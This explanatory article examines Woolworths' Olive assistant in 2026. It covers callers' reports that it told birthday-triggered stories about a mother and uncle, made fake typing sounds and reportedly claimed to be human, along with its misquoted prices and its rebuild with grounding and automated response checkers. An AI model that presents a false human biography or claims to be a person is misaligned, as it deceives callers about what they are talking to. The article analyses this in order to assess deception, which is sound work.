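# Olive, the Woolworths phone assistant that told callers about its mother (2026)

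## What Olive is and what callers reported in February 2026

In February 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths posted complaints about Olive, the automated assistant that answers the company's customer service line. They wrote that Olive had asked for their date of birth and then started talking about a mother or an uncle born in the same year. One customer also wrote that Olive had claimed to be a real person. Woolworths said an employee had written the birthday lines years earlier and the company had since removed them.

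Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, writes in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) that Woolworths Group runs Australia's largest supermarket chain. The South African retailer of the same name is a different company. Woolworths Group says Olive has been in use since 2018. McGuire (2026), in *Woolworths' AI Assistant Olive Goes Rogue, Discusses Its Mother*, credits the idea for Olive to WooliesX, the group's digital division.

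Olive was originally meant to answer simple questions in place of human staff. According to iTnews' *Woolies primes Olive AI for call centre action*, WooliesX manager Joshua Rogers told a Google conference in 2019 that customers kept ringing the contact centre, which had about 400 agents, for plain facts they couldn't get any other way. Olive could give a store's location and opening hours, answer common questions, manage a shopping list, and help customers arrange refunds for missing or damaged groceries. Customers could reach it through a chat window on the website, a Google Home speaker, the messaging service Google Hangouts, or the automated menu on the phone line.

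By 2026 that phone menu was hard to avoid. Katharyn Moger, who leads Woolworths' work on AI for customers, told a Google event in Sydney that Olive handled over 70 percent of the interactions coming into the contact centre. Her colleague Ducas Francis put the volume at half a million conversations a month. iTnews' *Woolworths to remake its 'Everyday' chatbot into an agentic loyalty assistant* reports both figures. People rang to track an order, ask for a refund or move a delivery to another day. For some of these requests, Olive first asked for personal details, including a date of birth and postcode, and it told the family stories in the middle of those questions.

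An assistant of this kind can play a scripted response or generate a new one. A person writes a scripted response in advance, and the system plays it whenever a call meets a set condition, such as the caller having just given a date of birth. Moger described the original Olive as a deterministic bot, meaning an assistant that follows fixed conversation paths and gives only replies its designers have already settled. A generated response is composed during the call by a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text. The model repeatedly predicts what should come next, and two callers who say the same thing may get different answers.

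Callers cannot hear whether a remark is scripted or generated by a language model. If it is scripted, somebody chose the words and when customers would hear them, and the company can remove it by deleting a line, whereas quite possibly nobody at the company has ever seen a generated remark. Cam Wilson, who writes the Australian technology newsletter The Sizzle, reported that Woolworths attributed Olive's family references to deliberate scripting. The company thereby ruled out hallucination, the usual name for a false statement that a language model generates as if it were true. Many readers in early 2026 would have assumed that explanation on hearing that a supermarket's AI had a mother.

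### The calls

The earliest complaint with a known date is a Reddit post, which Roche (2026) dates to 12 February in *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses*. The customer had received a text message with instructions to phone Woolworths about rescheduling a delivery. Olive answered and asked for the customer's date of birth. When the customer gave it, Olive "started rambling about how its mother was born in the same year". The customer also heard something about "creating photos". Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats* gives the post's title as "Olive AI started telling me about its mother on the phone?"

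The same user described a second conversation, in which Olive talked about an uncle. OverSixty, an Australian lifestyle site, and Mediaweek both carry the user's account. Olive said that the uncle, too, was born in the caller's birth year. "He was one of the 1st ever fuel cells," it said, and suggested that this might be where it got its own energy. It then went straight to the next item on its list, the caller's postcode.

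Another Reddit user, LyndonM, had been trying to reach a member of staff. In a comment quoted by OverSixty, LyndonM wrote that Olive "made fake typing sounds when looking something up" and that, after asking for a birthdate, it "bonds" (LyndonM's quotation marks) with the caller by mentioning a relative born in the same year. Wilson reports that by the end of the call LyndonM had come to "hate olive and wish her harm".

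On 24 February the story spread to X, where a user called @verynormalman wrote that their mother had rung Woolworths and that Olive "kept claiming to be a real person" and talked about "memories of its mother and her angry voice". The user had then searched the web and found somebody on Reddit with the same experience.

No known complaint dates from 2025. The oldest complaint with a date in the coverage is the post of 12 February, though Wilson writes of reports "over the past month", which could go back to late January.

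### From Reddit to the news agencies

Around the time the complaints surfaced, in the last week of February, Woolworths chief executive Amanda Bardwell told investors that a partnership with Google would turn Olive from a search and question tool into a "conversational shopping companion". Mediaweek and OverSixty both reported this alongside the posts about the angry mother, and OverSixty added that Olive sometimes quoted the wrong price for everyday groceries.

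The Australian Financial Review published McGuire's report on its site on the evening of 26 February. The Sydney Morning Herald also covered the story, and the news site Crikey obtained an explanation from a Woolworths spokesperson. By the next afternoon, the news agency AFP had sent the story abroad. New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, ran a version titled *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026), which took the company's statement from Australian media because Woolworths had not answered AFP's questions. A later version, published by eNCA under the same headline, includes a reply to AFP. The Taipei Times printed the story on 28 February. The BBC also received the company's statement, according to CDO Magazine's *Woolworths Group Tweaks AI Chatbot After Customers Criticize “Human” Persona* (2026).

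Some of this coverage did not clearly separate scripted from generated speech. Roche presented the episode as a warning about generative AI without proper safeguards, although the same article calls the banter scripted. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI, reproduces that article as its only report on the incident in *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses* (2026). In the database's title for the case, Olive "reportedly generated" the anecdotes after an upgrade to Google's Gemini, but Roche had written that customers would get the Gemini version later in the year. Even the AFP story, which gives the company's account correctly, ends with a reminder that AI agents can hallucinate. A reader who knew the case only from these reports could easily conclude that a language model had made up the anecdotes about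 Olive's family.

### What the callers objected to

The posts are short and angry, and they run together several grievances that are worth taking apart.

The plainest complaint is about time. The first Reddit user was already annoyed at having to phone, and complained of "some robot babbling to me". LyndonM objected to "wasting completely unnecessary time". Callers have to wait for the voice to finish a joke that they could skip on a website. In the fuel-cell call, the postcode question came only after the story about the uncle. This is a small but real inconvenience for somebody who wants a delivery moved, whatever the story is about.

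The second grievance is about intimacy. A date of birth is personal information, and the caller had little choice about giving it because moving the delivery required an identity check. Olive then used the answer to start a friendly conversation. "My mother was born that year" is a harmless remark between two people who have just met, but it is out of place in an identity check, where one side asks all the questions. LyndonM's "ick cringe factor" seems to be mostly about this, as does the sarcasm about bonding.

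Misleading callers about whether they are talking to a machine is more serious than either, but far fewer people complained about it. Neither Reddit user was fooled. The first called Olive a robot and an AI. LyndonM recognised the typing sounds as fake and resented the pretence. Olive has no keyboard, and the noise serves only to suggest that someone is typing. Only the X post describes Olive actually claiming to be human, and its writer does not say whether the mother believed it.

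### How good the evidence is

These reports come from a handful of posts, which describe the calls of perhaps three people. CDO Magazine quotes a Reddit user who "haaaaate[d]" the fake banter. That user is probably LyndonM again, since AFP attributes the phrase "fake banter" to the user who complained about the typing sounds. The accounts are also not wholly independent, because the X user had read about the Reddit case before posting.

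A Woolworths spokesperson confirmed that Olive had been telling family stories in its birthday responses and said who had written them. The exact wording remains uncertain. The uncle's lines are detailed enough to suggest that the caller noted them down or listened closely the second time, while the remark about photos is a fragment that a distracted person half heard.

The evidence that Olive claimed to be a real person is much weaker. It comes from a single post that relayed what a parent had said about a phone call. No recording of the call is known, and the company's statement, as the press quoted it, deals with birthdays and does not address this claim. The fuel-cell joke also counts slightly against it, because the joke only works if Olive is a machine with machines for relatives, so whoever wrote it was not trying to pass Olive off as a woman in a call centre. However, the "angry voice"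 appears in neither of the Reddit accounts, which suggests that the parent did hear something the others had not. A person who hears a machine talk about its mother, her voice and its own memories could fairly sum that up as claiming to be real, whether or not Olive ever used those words. That reading fits everything known about the call, but it is a guess. AFP nevertheless put "claiming to be human" in its headline, and so the least certain part of the story spread the furthest.

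The posts are also a poor guide to how many people heard the lines. A scripted response plays every time a call meets its condition, so with half a million conversations a month, many more people very likely heard the lines than the few who complained. Woolworths has not said how many calls included a birthday remark.

The Woolworths spokesperson told Mediaweek and other outlets that feedback since 2018 had been "very positive, with many noting its personality", but gave no figures. Roche found the mood online more amused than hostile and called it "positive confusion". Moger also spoke of high customer satisfaction when she described Olive to the audience in Sydney, but iTnews reports that she attributed it to Olive making things like refunds easy.

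## How the family stories got into the phone calls

Woolworths explained the family stories in two sentences of its statement. The spokesperson said a team member wrote "a number of responses about birthdays" for Olive "several years ago" as "a more personal way for Olive to connect with customers", and that the company had recently removed them because of customer feedback. Mediaweek printed the full statement, and most of the other coverage relies on the same few lines for its explanation. In the agency story that RNZ ran, Woolworths accepted that it had programmed Olive to respond this way. OverSixty adds that the employee wanted to give the bot a quirky personality.

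The spokesperson did not name the employee, give the year, or say how many lines there were or whether anybody had to approve them. The spokesperson also gave no date for the lines' removal, only "recently". The lines were still playing around 12 February, the date of the first known complaint, and Roche, writing on 26 February, described the adjustments as still under way. By the end of the month, newspapers were carrying the statement that the lines were gone, so the company probably deleted them in the second half of February.

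### The phone system

The phone version of Olive combined two products. Genesys, which sells call-centre software, supplied the system that answers and queues calls. Google supplied Dialogflow, a cloud service for building assistants that people can talk to in ordinary sentences. Genesys' *Conversational AI ingenuity*, a customer story about Woolworths, dates the work to the COVID-19 pandemic, when the retailer's online business was doubling every year and customers were waiting longer on the phone. The link to Dialogflow may be older, because iTnews described it in 2019.

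Alex Colorado, the engineering manager who led the conversational AI team at WooliesX, told Genesys in an interview that callers had used the earlier phone menus by pressing keys. With Dialogflow, a caller could say that the eggs had arrived broken. Olive would use the caller's phone number to find the latest order, check that it contained eggs, note the reason and process the refund. Colorado described a team of designers, developers and "AI trainers" who built these conversations together, and said Woolworths might try making the tone "more sympathetic or fun". Writing a few jokes for the bot would not have been unusual for someone on such a team.

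Colorado also listed identity checks among the jobs that Olive could do without staff. According to Genesys, when a caller asks for a person, the system identifies the reason for the call and picks the right queue. By then the caller has passed the identity check and doesn't have to repeat anything. This is probably why Olive asked for a date of birth even from callers who only wanted to reach a person, such as the Reddit user LyndonM, who heard about one of Olive's relatives while waiting.

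In 2019 Dialogflow handled Olive's conversations on voice channels, while software from a start-up called Inbenta handled those in the website's chat window. Woolworths may have changed this since. All the known family stories come from phone calls, and anyone who typed a birthday into the chat window in February 2026 to test Olive may have reached different software.

### From a spoken answer to a stored reply

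Google sells Dialogflow in two editions, and Woolworths has not said publicly which one Olive used. Google Cloud's *Dialogflow ES basics* explains the simpler one. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, which Dialogflow compares with a set of intents. An intent is a category of request, such as moving a delivery, and designers define it by giving examples of what customers might say. Machine learning extends the examples to similar phrases, so designers don't have to list every wording. Dialogflow picks the intent that fits best, extracts any details it needs, such as a date or a time, and returns a reply.

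By default, that reply is scripted. Google calls this a static response. Woolworths could fairly call the old Olive an AI because it used machine learning to interpret callers' speech, but this basic set-up doesn't compose sentences.

Many requests need several details, and Google Cloud's *Actions and parameters* describes how a bot collects them. The designer marks each detail as required, writes a question for it and puts the questions in order. The bot then keeps asking until it has every required detail. In Google's example, a customer tells a clothing shop's bot that they want a T-shirt, and the bot asks in turn how many, what colour and what size. If the customer gives two of the details at once, the bot asks only for what is still missing.

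The last step is to turn the written reply into speech. Google Cloud's *Detect intent with audio output* gives the example of a caller who says "book a room". Dialogflow matches the words to an intent for room reservations. It then returns a written reply, which offers to help and asks where, and a recording of a synthetic voice reading it aloud. If the designer has stored several pieces of text for the same turn, the voice reads them one after another without a break, so a caller would hear a joke run straight into a request for a postcode.

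### One call, reconstructed

The following call is a reconstruction from the customers' reports and Google's documentation. Woolworths has not confirmed the details.

A customer rings to move a delivery. The Genesys system answers and passes the sound to Dialogflow, which matches the request to an intent that requires an identity check by date of birth and then postcode. Olive asks for the date of birth, and the customer says "the fourth of May 1970". Speech recognition turns this into text, and Dialogflow, which has a built-in category for dates, converts it into a standard form with the year, month and day in fixed places. A short piece of Woolworths' own software looks up the year in a table of remarks, finds a line about an uncle and puts it before the next question. The synthetic voice reads out the remark and then asks for the postcode. Once the customer gives it, the check is complete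 and the call moves on to the delivery.

Dialogflow normally contacts a company's software only after it has collected every required detail. Google Cloud's *Webhook for slot filling* describes a setting that makes Dialogflow contact the software after every turn, sending the details collected so far and blanks for the missing ones. Google suggests using it to customise follow-up questions. The natural time to add a remark about the year would be when the birth date is filled in and the postcode is still blank.

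A simpler explanation is that Olive may never have looked up the year, since "My uncle was born that year" can follow any date of birth. Dialogflow lets designers write several versions of the same question to vary how the bot sounds, and an employee could have written half a dozen ways to ask for a postcode, each beginning with a different relative. The reports give this some support, because the same Reddit user heard about a mother in one conversation and an uncle in another. If the user gave the same date of birth both times, a table with only one line for each year would have produced the same relative twice. In that case, either the table held several lines for that year or Olive picked a remark without using the year.

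In all these versions a person wrote the words, and removing them would have been a small job. Genesys' *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX integration overview* warns companies against removing whole intents from a bot that is in use, because calls that rely on them will fail. Deleting a joke leaves the intent in place, so Olive would still ask for the date of birth and the postcode, without the joke in between.

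### Machines for relatives

The only line about Olive's family that survives more or less whole is the one about an uncle who was a fuel cell, a device that makes electricity from a fuel such as hydrogen. The mother had something to do with creating photos. Both relatives sound like machines, and the mother may well have been a camera.

The birth year suggests that the writer also tailored the joke to each caller, perhaps by working through a list of inventions by date, so that callers would hear about a machine that first appeared in the year they were born. Uri Gal makes a similar guess in the University of Sydney article, writing that a birthdate probably triggered a matching "fun fact" from an old decision tree, a branching set of stored replies.

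The fuel cell fits this idea only loosely. The Welsh scientist William Grove built the first one around 1839, too early to be any caller's birth year. Engineers didn't get fuel cells to do much useful work until the mid-twentieth century, though, and "one of the 1st ever" could refer to one from that period. One user also heard both stories, so a camera and a fuel cell would both have to date from that user's birth year, which nobody has published. Both problems go away if the relatives are machines but the years mean nothing in particular. Either reading is an inference from two remarks, one of them half remembered.

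If it is right, the employee wrote lines that hinted Olive was a machine, and at least one family took them as a claim to be human. That could easily happen, because the sentence about the mother comes first and sounds ordinary. To get the joke, a caller then has to catch one odd noun a few seconds later, in a synthetic voice, while thinking about a delivery. The joke would have worked much better on a screen, where its author presumably first read it. A caller who missed the noun would hear only a voice reminiscing about its mother. Even the first Reddit user, who knew that Olive was a bot, came away with only "something about it creating photos".

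The angry voice in the post on X might be part of the same sort of joke, since many machines are loud, but nobody has reported the rest of that line.

### Whether a language model made it up

The competing explanation is that Woolworths had upgraded Olive with Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience, a Google product based on large language models, and that the new Olive made up the stories about its family. The AI Incident Database's *Woolworths Group* page presents the case this way, listing it as Incident 1393 and naming Google as a developer of the system.

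The idea probably came from Roche's article, the entry's only source, which the AI Incident Database keeps in full as *Report 6906* (2026). Roche wrote that Woolworths had expanded its Google partnership in January "by upgrading its chatbot with Gemini Enterprise". This wording suggests the upgrade was complete, but customers were still waiting for the new version.

*Woolworths’ Chatbot Went Rogue*, an article in the retail trade publication The Robin Report, quotes the company's statement but calls the birthday scripts "only one part of the jigsaw", and blames the rest on a failure to set limits for the language model behind Olive. Its evidence is personal-sounding comments and fake typing noises. But the comments it quotes are the same family stories from the same posts, and a designer can add a recording of a keyboard to any phone menu without a language model.

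The idea was plausible. Roche also quotes an X user whose employer had brought an OpenAI agent into its call centres. According to the user, the agent told several customers that it had been promoted at work and that it wished its dead father could have been there to celebrate. If the post is accurate, language models on customer service lines sometimes make up relatives.

Woolworths also had a reason to prefer the explanation that the stories were an unnamed employee's old joke. It had just promoted a Google-powered Olive to investors, and an old joke is much less embarrassing than an expensive new product that generates false stories, so the company's word alone shouldn't settle the matter.

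The dates are stronger evidence that callers were not talking to the Gemini version. The family stories date from February. In January, iTnews' *Woolworths to incorporate agentic AI into its Olive chatbot* reported the Gemini version as a plan. iTnews' *Woolworths gives agentic-powered Olive chatbot to its 200,000 staff* (2026) reports that a Woolworths technology director, Venky Erode Sivasubramaniyam, told a Google conference in Las Vegas in April that it had gone live the week before, and only for the group's 200,000 or so staff. Woolworths Group's *Woolworths takes the hassle out of the weekly shop* (2026) announced the upgrade to the public on 29 June, and shoppers were due to get it in July. Callers in February could have reached the Gemini version only if Woolworths had quietly tried it out on its customer service line two months before giving it to employees, and there is no sign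 that it did.

Later remarks by the company's managers about the old system support the same conclusion. Ducas Francis told the Google event in Sydney that the Dialogflow version of Olive had used "deterministic flows", which handled more complex requests poorly. His colleague Katharyn Moger said that Woolworths had first given generative AI to its contact centre staff, to look up information and write up calls, while it was still "struggling to figure out" how to offer it to customers safely. These remarks are better evidence than the statement to the press because both managers were there to explain why Woolworths had bought something new, not to answer questions about Olive's mother.

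The pattern in the calls is weaker evidence, but it supports the same conclusion as the rest. Both Reddit users heard about a relative just after giving a date of birth, and in both cases the relative was born in the same year. In the one exchange a user described in detail, Olive then went straight on to the postcode. A company could instruct a language model to behave like this. But a model that had started inventing relatives without such instructions would probably have mentioned them at other moments too, and neither Reddit user described that. The X post doesn't say what came before the mother's angry voice.

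Gal traces the mother to an old script, but writes in the same article that a large language model powers Olive. The Olive web page also carried a warning in February that the assistant "is powered by AI and may make mistakes". These statements are compatible with the script if different parts of Olive worked differently. Wilson reports in *Woolworths AI assistant keeps telling people that it has a mother* that the company said Olive used pre-programmed scripts for "some responses", and it apparently didn't say what produced the others. Part of Olive may therefore have used a language model that month, but the script is by far the better explanation for the birthday lines.

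### Why February, and who was "a real person"

An old script explains where the stories came from, but not why there are no known complaints about them from before February 2026. If the lines had been in place for several years, many callers should have heard them by then.

Call volume may partly explain why the complaints surfaced when they did. Genesys' customer story put Olive's phone traffic at "thousands of calls each week", whereas Francis spoke in 2026 of half a million conversations a month. The two figures may not count the same thing, but Olive was clearly talking to far more people than it once had. Publicity probably explains much of the rest. The X user had already found the Reddit thread, which suggests that one complaint can prompt another. Three callers in a month is also a small cluster, and people may have heard the lines for years without complaining.

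Something else in the system may also have changed. Colorado told Genesys that Woolworths hoped to move to Genesys Cloud, a newer version of the call platform, but no public record shows whether it had done so by February. Such a move can change the bot's voice, because the platform's speech software can replace the bot's own. An old joke told in a more natural voice might well seem new and rather creepy to callers. A change to the identity check could have had a similar effect by asking more callers for a date of birth.

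In an undated job advertisement, *Conversation Designer*, Woolworths Group sought someone to maintain deterministic conversation flows and write instructions for generative models. The advertisement doesn't show that any of the generative work had reached the phone line by February.

The claim to be "a real person" is the hardest part to trace, because none of the quoted birthday lines contains it. The phrase may be the family's summary of a confusing call. If Olive did say it, it may have come from another script that nobody has described, since designers can store an answer to "are you a real person?" as easily as one about opening hours. Olive could also have used the phrase without claiming to be human, for instance when offering to put the caller through to a real person.

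Woolworths has not published Olive's script or a recording of any of the calls, and nobody outside the company is known to have seen the script. A recording, or a copy of the script showing when each line was last edited, would answer most of the questions about how the family stories got into the calls.

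## The wrong prices and the rebuilding of Olive

Deleting the birthday lines did not fix a second fault, which became public the same week. Journalists who tried Olive in late February found that it sometimes gave a different price from the one on Woolworths' website. OverSixty reported that this happened even with common groceries, though Olive gave correct prices for other items. According to Particle.news' *Woolworths Reins In 'Olive' After Odd Banter and Pricing Errors*, a machine-written summary of the coverage, the Melbourne newspaper The Age ran the test and the wrong prices were for canned tomatoes.

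Neither account gives a brand, a price or the number of products tested, so it is unclear how large the errors were or how many products they affected. Woolworths confirmed that it was looking into the problem, but no explanation from the company has appeared since.

Customers are much less likely to notice a wrong price than a story about Olive's mother, because a wrong price sounds just like a correct one. The testers caught the errors only by comparing Olive's answers with the website.

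### Two explanations for a wrong price

In his March article for the University of Sydney, Uri Gal suggested that weak grounding, rather than the old script, caused Olive to give out-of-date prices. Grounding is what engineers call connecting a large language model to a live source of facts, such as a price database. Without it, the model has no access to today's price of tomatoes.

Suppose a tin of tomatoes went up from $1.40 to $1.60 last week. A model with no connection to the price database can only produce a figure that sounds plausible. A well-grounded assistant looks up the tin, gets $1.60 and puts that in its answer. Grounding can fail if the software looks up a different size of tin, if its copy of the price list is a week old, or if the model ignores the figure it receives.

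Woolworths' managers later described the old Olive as a deterministic bot, both in the chat window and on the phone, which is hard to reconcile with Gal's account. Such a bot has no language model to make up a price. It would fetch a figure from a database and insert it into a prewritten sentence, so its answer could be wrong only if it fetched the wrong figure.

The mixed results don't settle the question. Most grocery prices don't change from week to week, so a price list a few days old would be right for most products and wrong for those that had since gone on or off special. Either a deterministic bot or a language model could have used such a list. A model working from memory alone fits the results less well, because it would have been unlikely to match any of the website's prices to the cent.

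Olive's response in Gal's own test looks more like that of a deterministic bot. He asked for the price of a specific product, and Olive checked whether it was in stock and explained the pickup fees. A bot that sorts each question into the nearest preset category could easily misclassify a price question as a stock question. A language model would more likely have given a price, right or wrong. But this was only one question, and Gal doesn't give its wording.

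In June, Katharyn Moger said, according to iTnews, that Olive "was born as" a deterministic bot, which leaves room for later additions. Wilson also writes that Olive had changed over the years from a website chatbot into an "AI-empowered digital assistant". A language model may therefore have answered product questions in February, even if it had nothing to do with the birthday lines. But the company's difficulty in offering generative AI to customers safely makes an ordinary data fault somewhat more likely. The cause remains unknown. Asking Olive for the price of the same tin ten times would have helped to identify it, since a language model that generates prices without looking them up tends to vary its answer, while a faulty lookup usually returns the same wrong figure.

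### Who answers for a wrong price

The warning on Olive's web page about mistakes ended with the words "Always check the product label." That is sensible advice about allergens but little use for prices, which in a shop are on the shelf ticket, not the product label. Gal thought the warning was hard to reconcile with Woolworths' promotion of Olive as a convenient source that customers could trust.

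He pointed to a Canadian case, Moffatt v Air Canada, to show who is responsible when a chatbot gets something wrong. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount for bereaved travellers afterwards. Air Canada did not allow claims after the purchase and refused to pay. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

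Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also did not accept that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

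A ruling by a Canadian small-claims tribunal doesn't bind anyone in Australia, which has its own law on misleading conduct. A Woolworths customer would also usually lose much less than Moffatt did. He had already bought his ticket when he learned the chatbot was wrong, whereas a Woolworths customer normally sees the actual price on the shelf or in the online basket before paying. The tribunal's point about checking is still awkward for Woolworths, because Olive's warning asks customers to do much the same thing, and customers who have to look up every price get little use from an assistant that quotes them.

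### The case about shelf tickets

Gal also thought Olive's wrong prices were harder to dismiss as an isolated technical glitch because Woolworths was already in court over its "Prices Dropped" promotion. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC (Australian Competition and Consumer Commission), had sued the company in 2024.

One of the ACCC's examples was a family pack of Oreo biscuits, which Woolworths had sold for $3.50 for almost two years. In November 2022 the company raised the price to $5.00 for 22 days, then put the biscuits on "Prices Dropped" at $4.50, a dollar more than before the increase. The ticket showed the previous price as $5.00. The ACCC made similar allegations about 266 products, sold at various times between September 2021 and May 2023.

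Justice Michael O'Bryan of the Federal Court of Australia ruled against Woolworths on 4 December 2026 in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Woolworths Group Ltd* (2026). He found that the discounts were not genuine because Woolworths had not sold the products at the higher price for a reasonable period. The court examined a sample of 12 products and found the tickets for all of them misleading, according to the regulator's former chair Allan Fels (2026) in *Woolworths misled shoppers. Hundreds of millions in fines could be next*. The court will consider penalties in 2027, and Woolworths is reviewing the decision and could still appeal. A court ruled against Woolworths' rival Coles in a similar case earlier in 2026, according to *Court rules that Woolworths misled shoppers with fake promos* by Andy Kollmorgen (2026) of the consumer group CHOICE.

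The case concerned tickets on shelves and on the website, not Olive, and the promotions in question had started by May 2023, almost three years before the press tested the assistant. As Fels points out, the tickets were literally true, since the price had dropped from a higher one, but they misled people by leaving out how briefly the higher price had applied. Olive's prices, by contrast, were wrong, and nobody has suggested that Woolworths intended them to be. The judgment gives customers a reason to distrust the company's discounts, but it does not show why Olive misquoted the price of tomatoes.

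### What Woolworths had already planned

Woolworths did not rebuild Olive in response to any of this. In January 2026, at a trade show in the United States, Google launched Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience, a set of ready-made AI agents for retailers that can carry out tasks for customers, such as filling a shopping cart, as well as answer questions. iTnews reported at the time that Woolworths was the first Australian retailer to sign up and wanted Olive to plan meals and find specials. The first dated complaint about Olive's mother came about a month later.

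Woolworths Group told investors about the new version of Olive on 25 February, in its *Half-Year Results Announcement* (2026). Mediaweek reported that the new version was due in the second half of the financial year, which ended on 28 June. Woolworths released it to staff in April, but customers did not get it until July, after the financial year had ended. Woolworths Group's *Full Year Results Announcement* (2026) nevertheless counted Olive's transformation among the year's achievements.

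iTnews put the time needed for the conversion at around six months. Counting back from the July release, the work began in January. Counting back from April, it began in about October 2025. Either way, Woolworths had started before any known complaint.

Woolworths removed the birthday lines and promised to look into the prices, the only steps that clearly followed the complaints. It may also have changed the new version because of what happened in February, but it hasn't said so.

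### How the new Olive gets a price

At the Google event in Sydney in June, Ducas Francis explained how the new Olive answers questions about products. A language model interprets the request, and a search system finds products that match it. The model then uses function calling, which means it sends a structured request to Woolworths' retail software for the current price and stock level. It writes its reply from that data instead of producing a price from memory. Francis called this the "first line of defense" against hallucination.

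This is the grounding that Gal thought Olive lacked. A live feed would also fix an out-of-date price list, if that was the problem in February. It would not by itself stop Olive from confusing two similar tins and giving the current price of the wrong one.

A second layer of checks comes after the model has drafted its answer. Venky Erode Sivasubramaniyam told Google's Las Vegas conference in April that Woolworths had built eight "agentic judges", automatic checkers that vet a response before the customer sees it. The iTnews report of the talk describes three of them:

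- The "number cruncher" recalculates every figure in an answer, including item prices, unit prices and serving sizes.
- The "product detective" checks product descriptions against legal and food safety requirements.
- The "goal judge" checks whether Olive did what the customer asked. If somebody wants dinner with a roast chicken for under $20 and the basket comes to $25, the answer fails and the judge alerts Woolworths.

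The number cruncher is the check that matters most for the February fault. Sivasubramaniyam's description could mean either that it looks up each price again or that it only redoes the arithmetic. If it only redoes the arithmetic, it would catch a wrong total but miss a wrong price that Olive had added up correctly.

The June announcement from Woolworths Group (2026) was vaguer than the conference talk. It said only that the company had put "guardrails" in place, in line with its existing safety, product and privacy requirements. A spokesperson told Canstar, a consumer comparison site, that the guardrails protect customers' information. The spokesperson also said Woolworths does not keep the photos of pantries and shopping lists that customers upload.

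No published rule covers what Olive may say about itself. One of the five judges that iTnews doesn't describe might check for invented relatives or a claim to be human, but Woolworths hasn't publicly mentioned such a check. The question matters more for the new version than for the old one, because nobody writes the new version's remarks in advance.

### What customers still have to check

Customers must review and approve everything in the basket before they pay. Amitabh Mall, who runs the company's digital business, said in the June release that Olive was meant to be "a helper and not a decider". The Google product can also handle the checkout if a shopper consents, though iTnews saw no sign in January that Woolworths planned to use that feature, at least at first.

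Approval is a reasonable safeguard against a misquoted price, because the basket shows what the customer will pay. It is less effective at stopping customers from buying things they don't need. According to an article the University of Sydney (2026) published in January, the assistant may have shaped many of the decisions about what to buy before a shopper reaches the checkout. Woolworths has an interest in how the assistant shapes those decisions. Sivasubramaniyam said in April that he wanted Olive to start by proposing a basket of regular purchases, which he put at roughly 80 percent of groceries. He also thought it could turn quick orders of a few items into bigger shops.

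The app already does part of this with Smart Baskets, a feature released alongside the new Olive. It predicts what a customer buys each week and can fill an online basket with one click. Canstar warned that shoppers in a hurry may approve the basket without reading it. It also pointed out that Olive's cheaper "smart swaps" come only from Woolworths' own range, so Olive won't tell customers when their usual coffee is half price at Coles.

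### The phone line

Woolworths announced the new Olive only for customers who use the app for pickup or delivery. The family stories came from phone calls, where it is less clear what has changed. Francis said Woolworths was also using Google's tools to improve customer support and spoke of replacing the old Dialogflow system. Coverage of his talk gives no date for replacing it on the phone line, so callers may still reach the deterministic bot.

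Woolworths has a strong reason to replace the old system. Olive already handled over 70 percent of contact-centre interactions, but Francis said the system was reaching its limit. He hoped the new one would take Olive past a target of finishing 80 percent of conversations without passing the customer to a person, a measure called the containment rate. If the two percentages measure the same thing, a rise from 70 to 80 percent would mean that about 50,000 more of the half a million monthly conversations never reach a member of staff.

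A high containment rate does not necessarily mean that customers are satisfied. Depending on how Woolworths calculates it, the rate could include callers who hung up because they couldn't get past the bot, along with those who got their refund in a minute.

Nobody is known to have repeated The Age's price test on the new version. Canstar's review covered the new version's features and the risk of overspending, but not the accuracy of its prices. The new Olive has better protection against wrong prices than the old one seems to have had, but the evidence for how well that protection works comes from Woolworths managers speaking at events held by the company that sold Woolworths the software.

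## Whether the humanlike design was deceptive

Both Reddit users disliked Olive's manner, but both knew it was a machine. Olive would have deceived callers only if it left them believing something false, and some of its humanlike features were much more likely to do that than others.

### What each feature could make a caller believe

The name Olive does very little on its own to deceive callers, since people also name boats and cyclones. The voice matters more. Callers used to recognise a synthetic voice within a sentence, but the more natural it sounds, the easier it is for them to assume they are talking to a person. It is hard to judge how natural Olive sounded in February because no recording is available.

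The typing sounds suggest a person at a keyboard. They have a practical use, because a silent pause on the phone can sound like a dropped call. But a soft tone or "one moment while I look that up" would fill the pause equally well, so the most likely reason for choosing typing sounds is that they made Olive seem more human.

Small talk such as "lovely, thanks" is mostly harmless because it makes a bot sound friendly without claiming anything about it. But a bot that says "My mother was born that year" is giving a false biography, which implies that it is a person.

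In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) asked people about lines of this kind. They took about 100 short exchanges from each of nine collections of dialogue and had American online workers rate whether a machine could truthfully give the reply, and whether they would be comfortable hearing a machine say it. After discarding careless answers, the researchers had 286 people's ratings of 880 exchanges.

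The respondents thought a machine could truthfully say almost everything in a collection of task conversations, such as restaurant bookings. The worst results came from a set of invented personal descriptions that developers use to give chatbots a character, where respondents judged about half the sentences impossible for a machine. Rescheduling a delivery is much like booking a table, so Olive could have done its whole job without saying anything that only a human could truthfully say.

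However, the respondents were uncomfortable with only about 30 percent of the personal descriptions, so they must have been comfortable with some lines that they thought no machine could truthfully say. This helps the case for Olive's birthday lines a little, because people evidently accept some make-believe from a machine. But the respondents knew from the instructions that the speaker was a machine, and they read each line on a screen and weren't trying to rearrange a delivery, as a caller might be. Each line also received only about four ratings.

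The fuel-cell line makes the false biography a joke, which corrects the impression the line's first sentence gives, but only for people who hear it properly.

An invented biography is also less deceptive if the audience expects fiction. PwC's *The art of story*, a consultancy's guide to designing voice assistants, praises Outer Space Alice, a program for Amazon's Alexa in which a teenage stowaway on the International Space Station tells children about her life. Alice's biography is as false as Olive's, but it is the point of the program, whereas people don't call a supermarket to hear a story.

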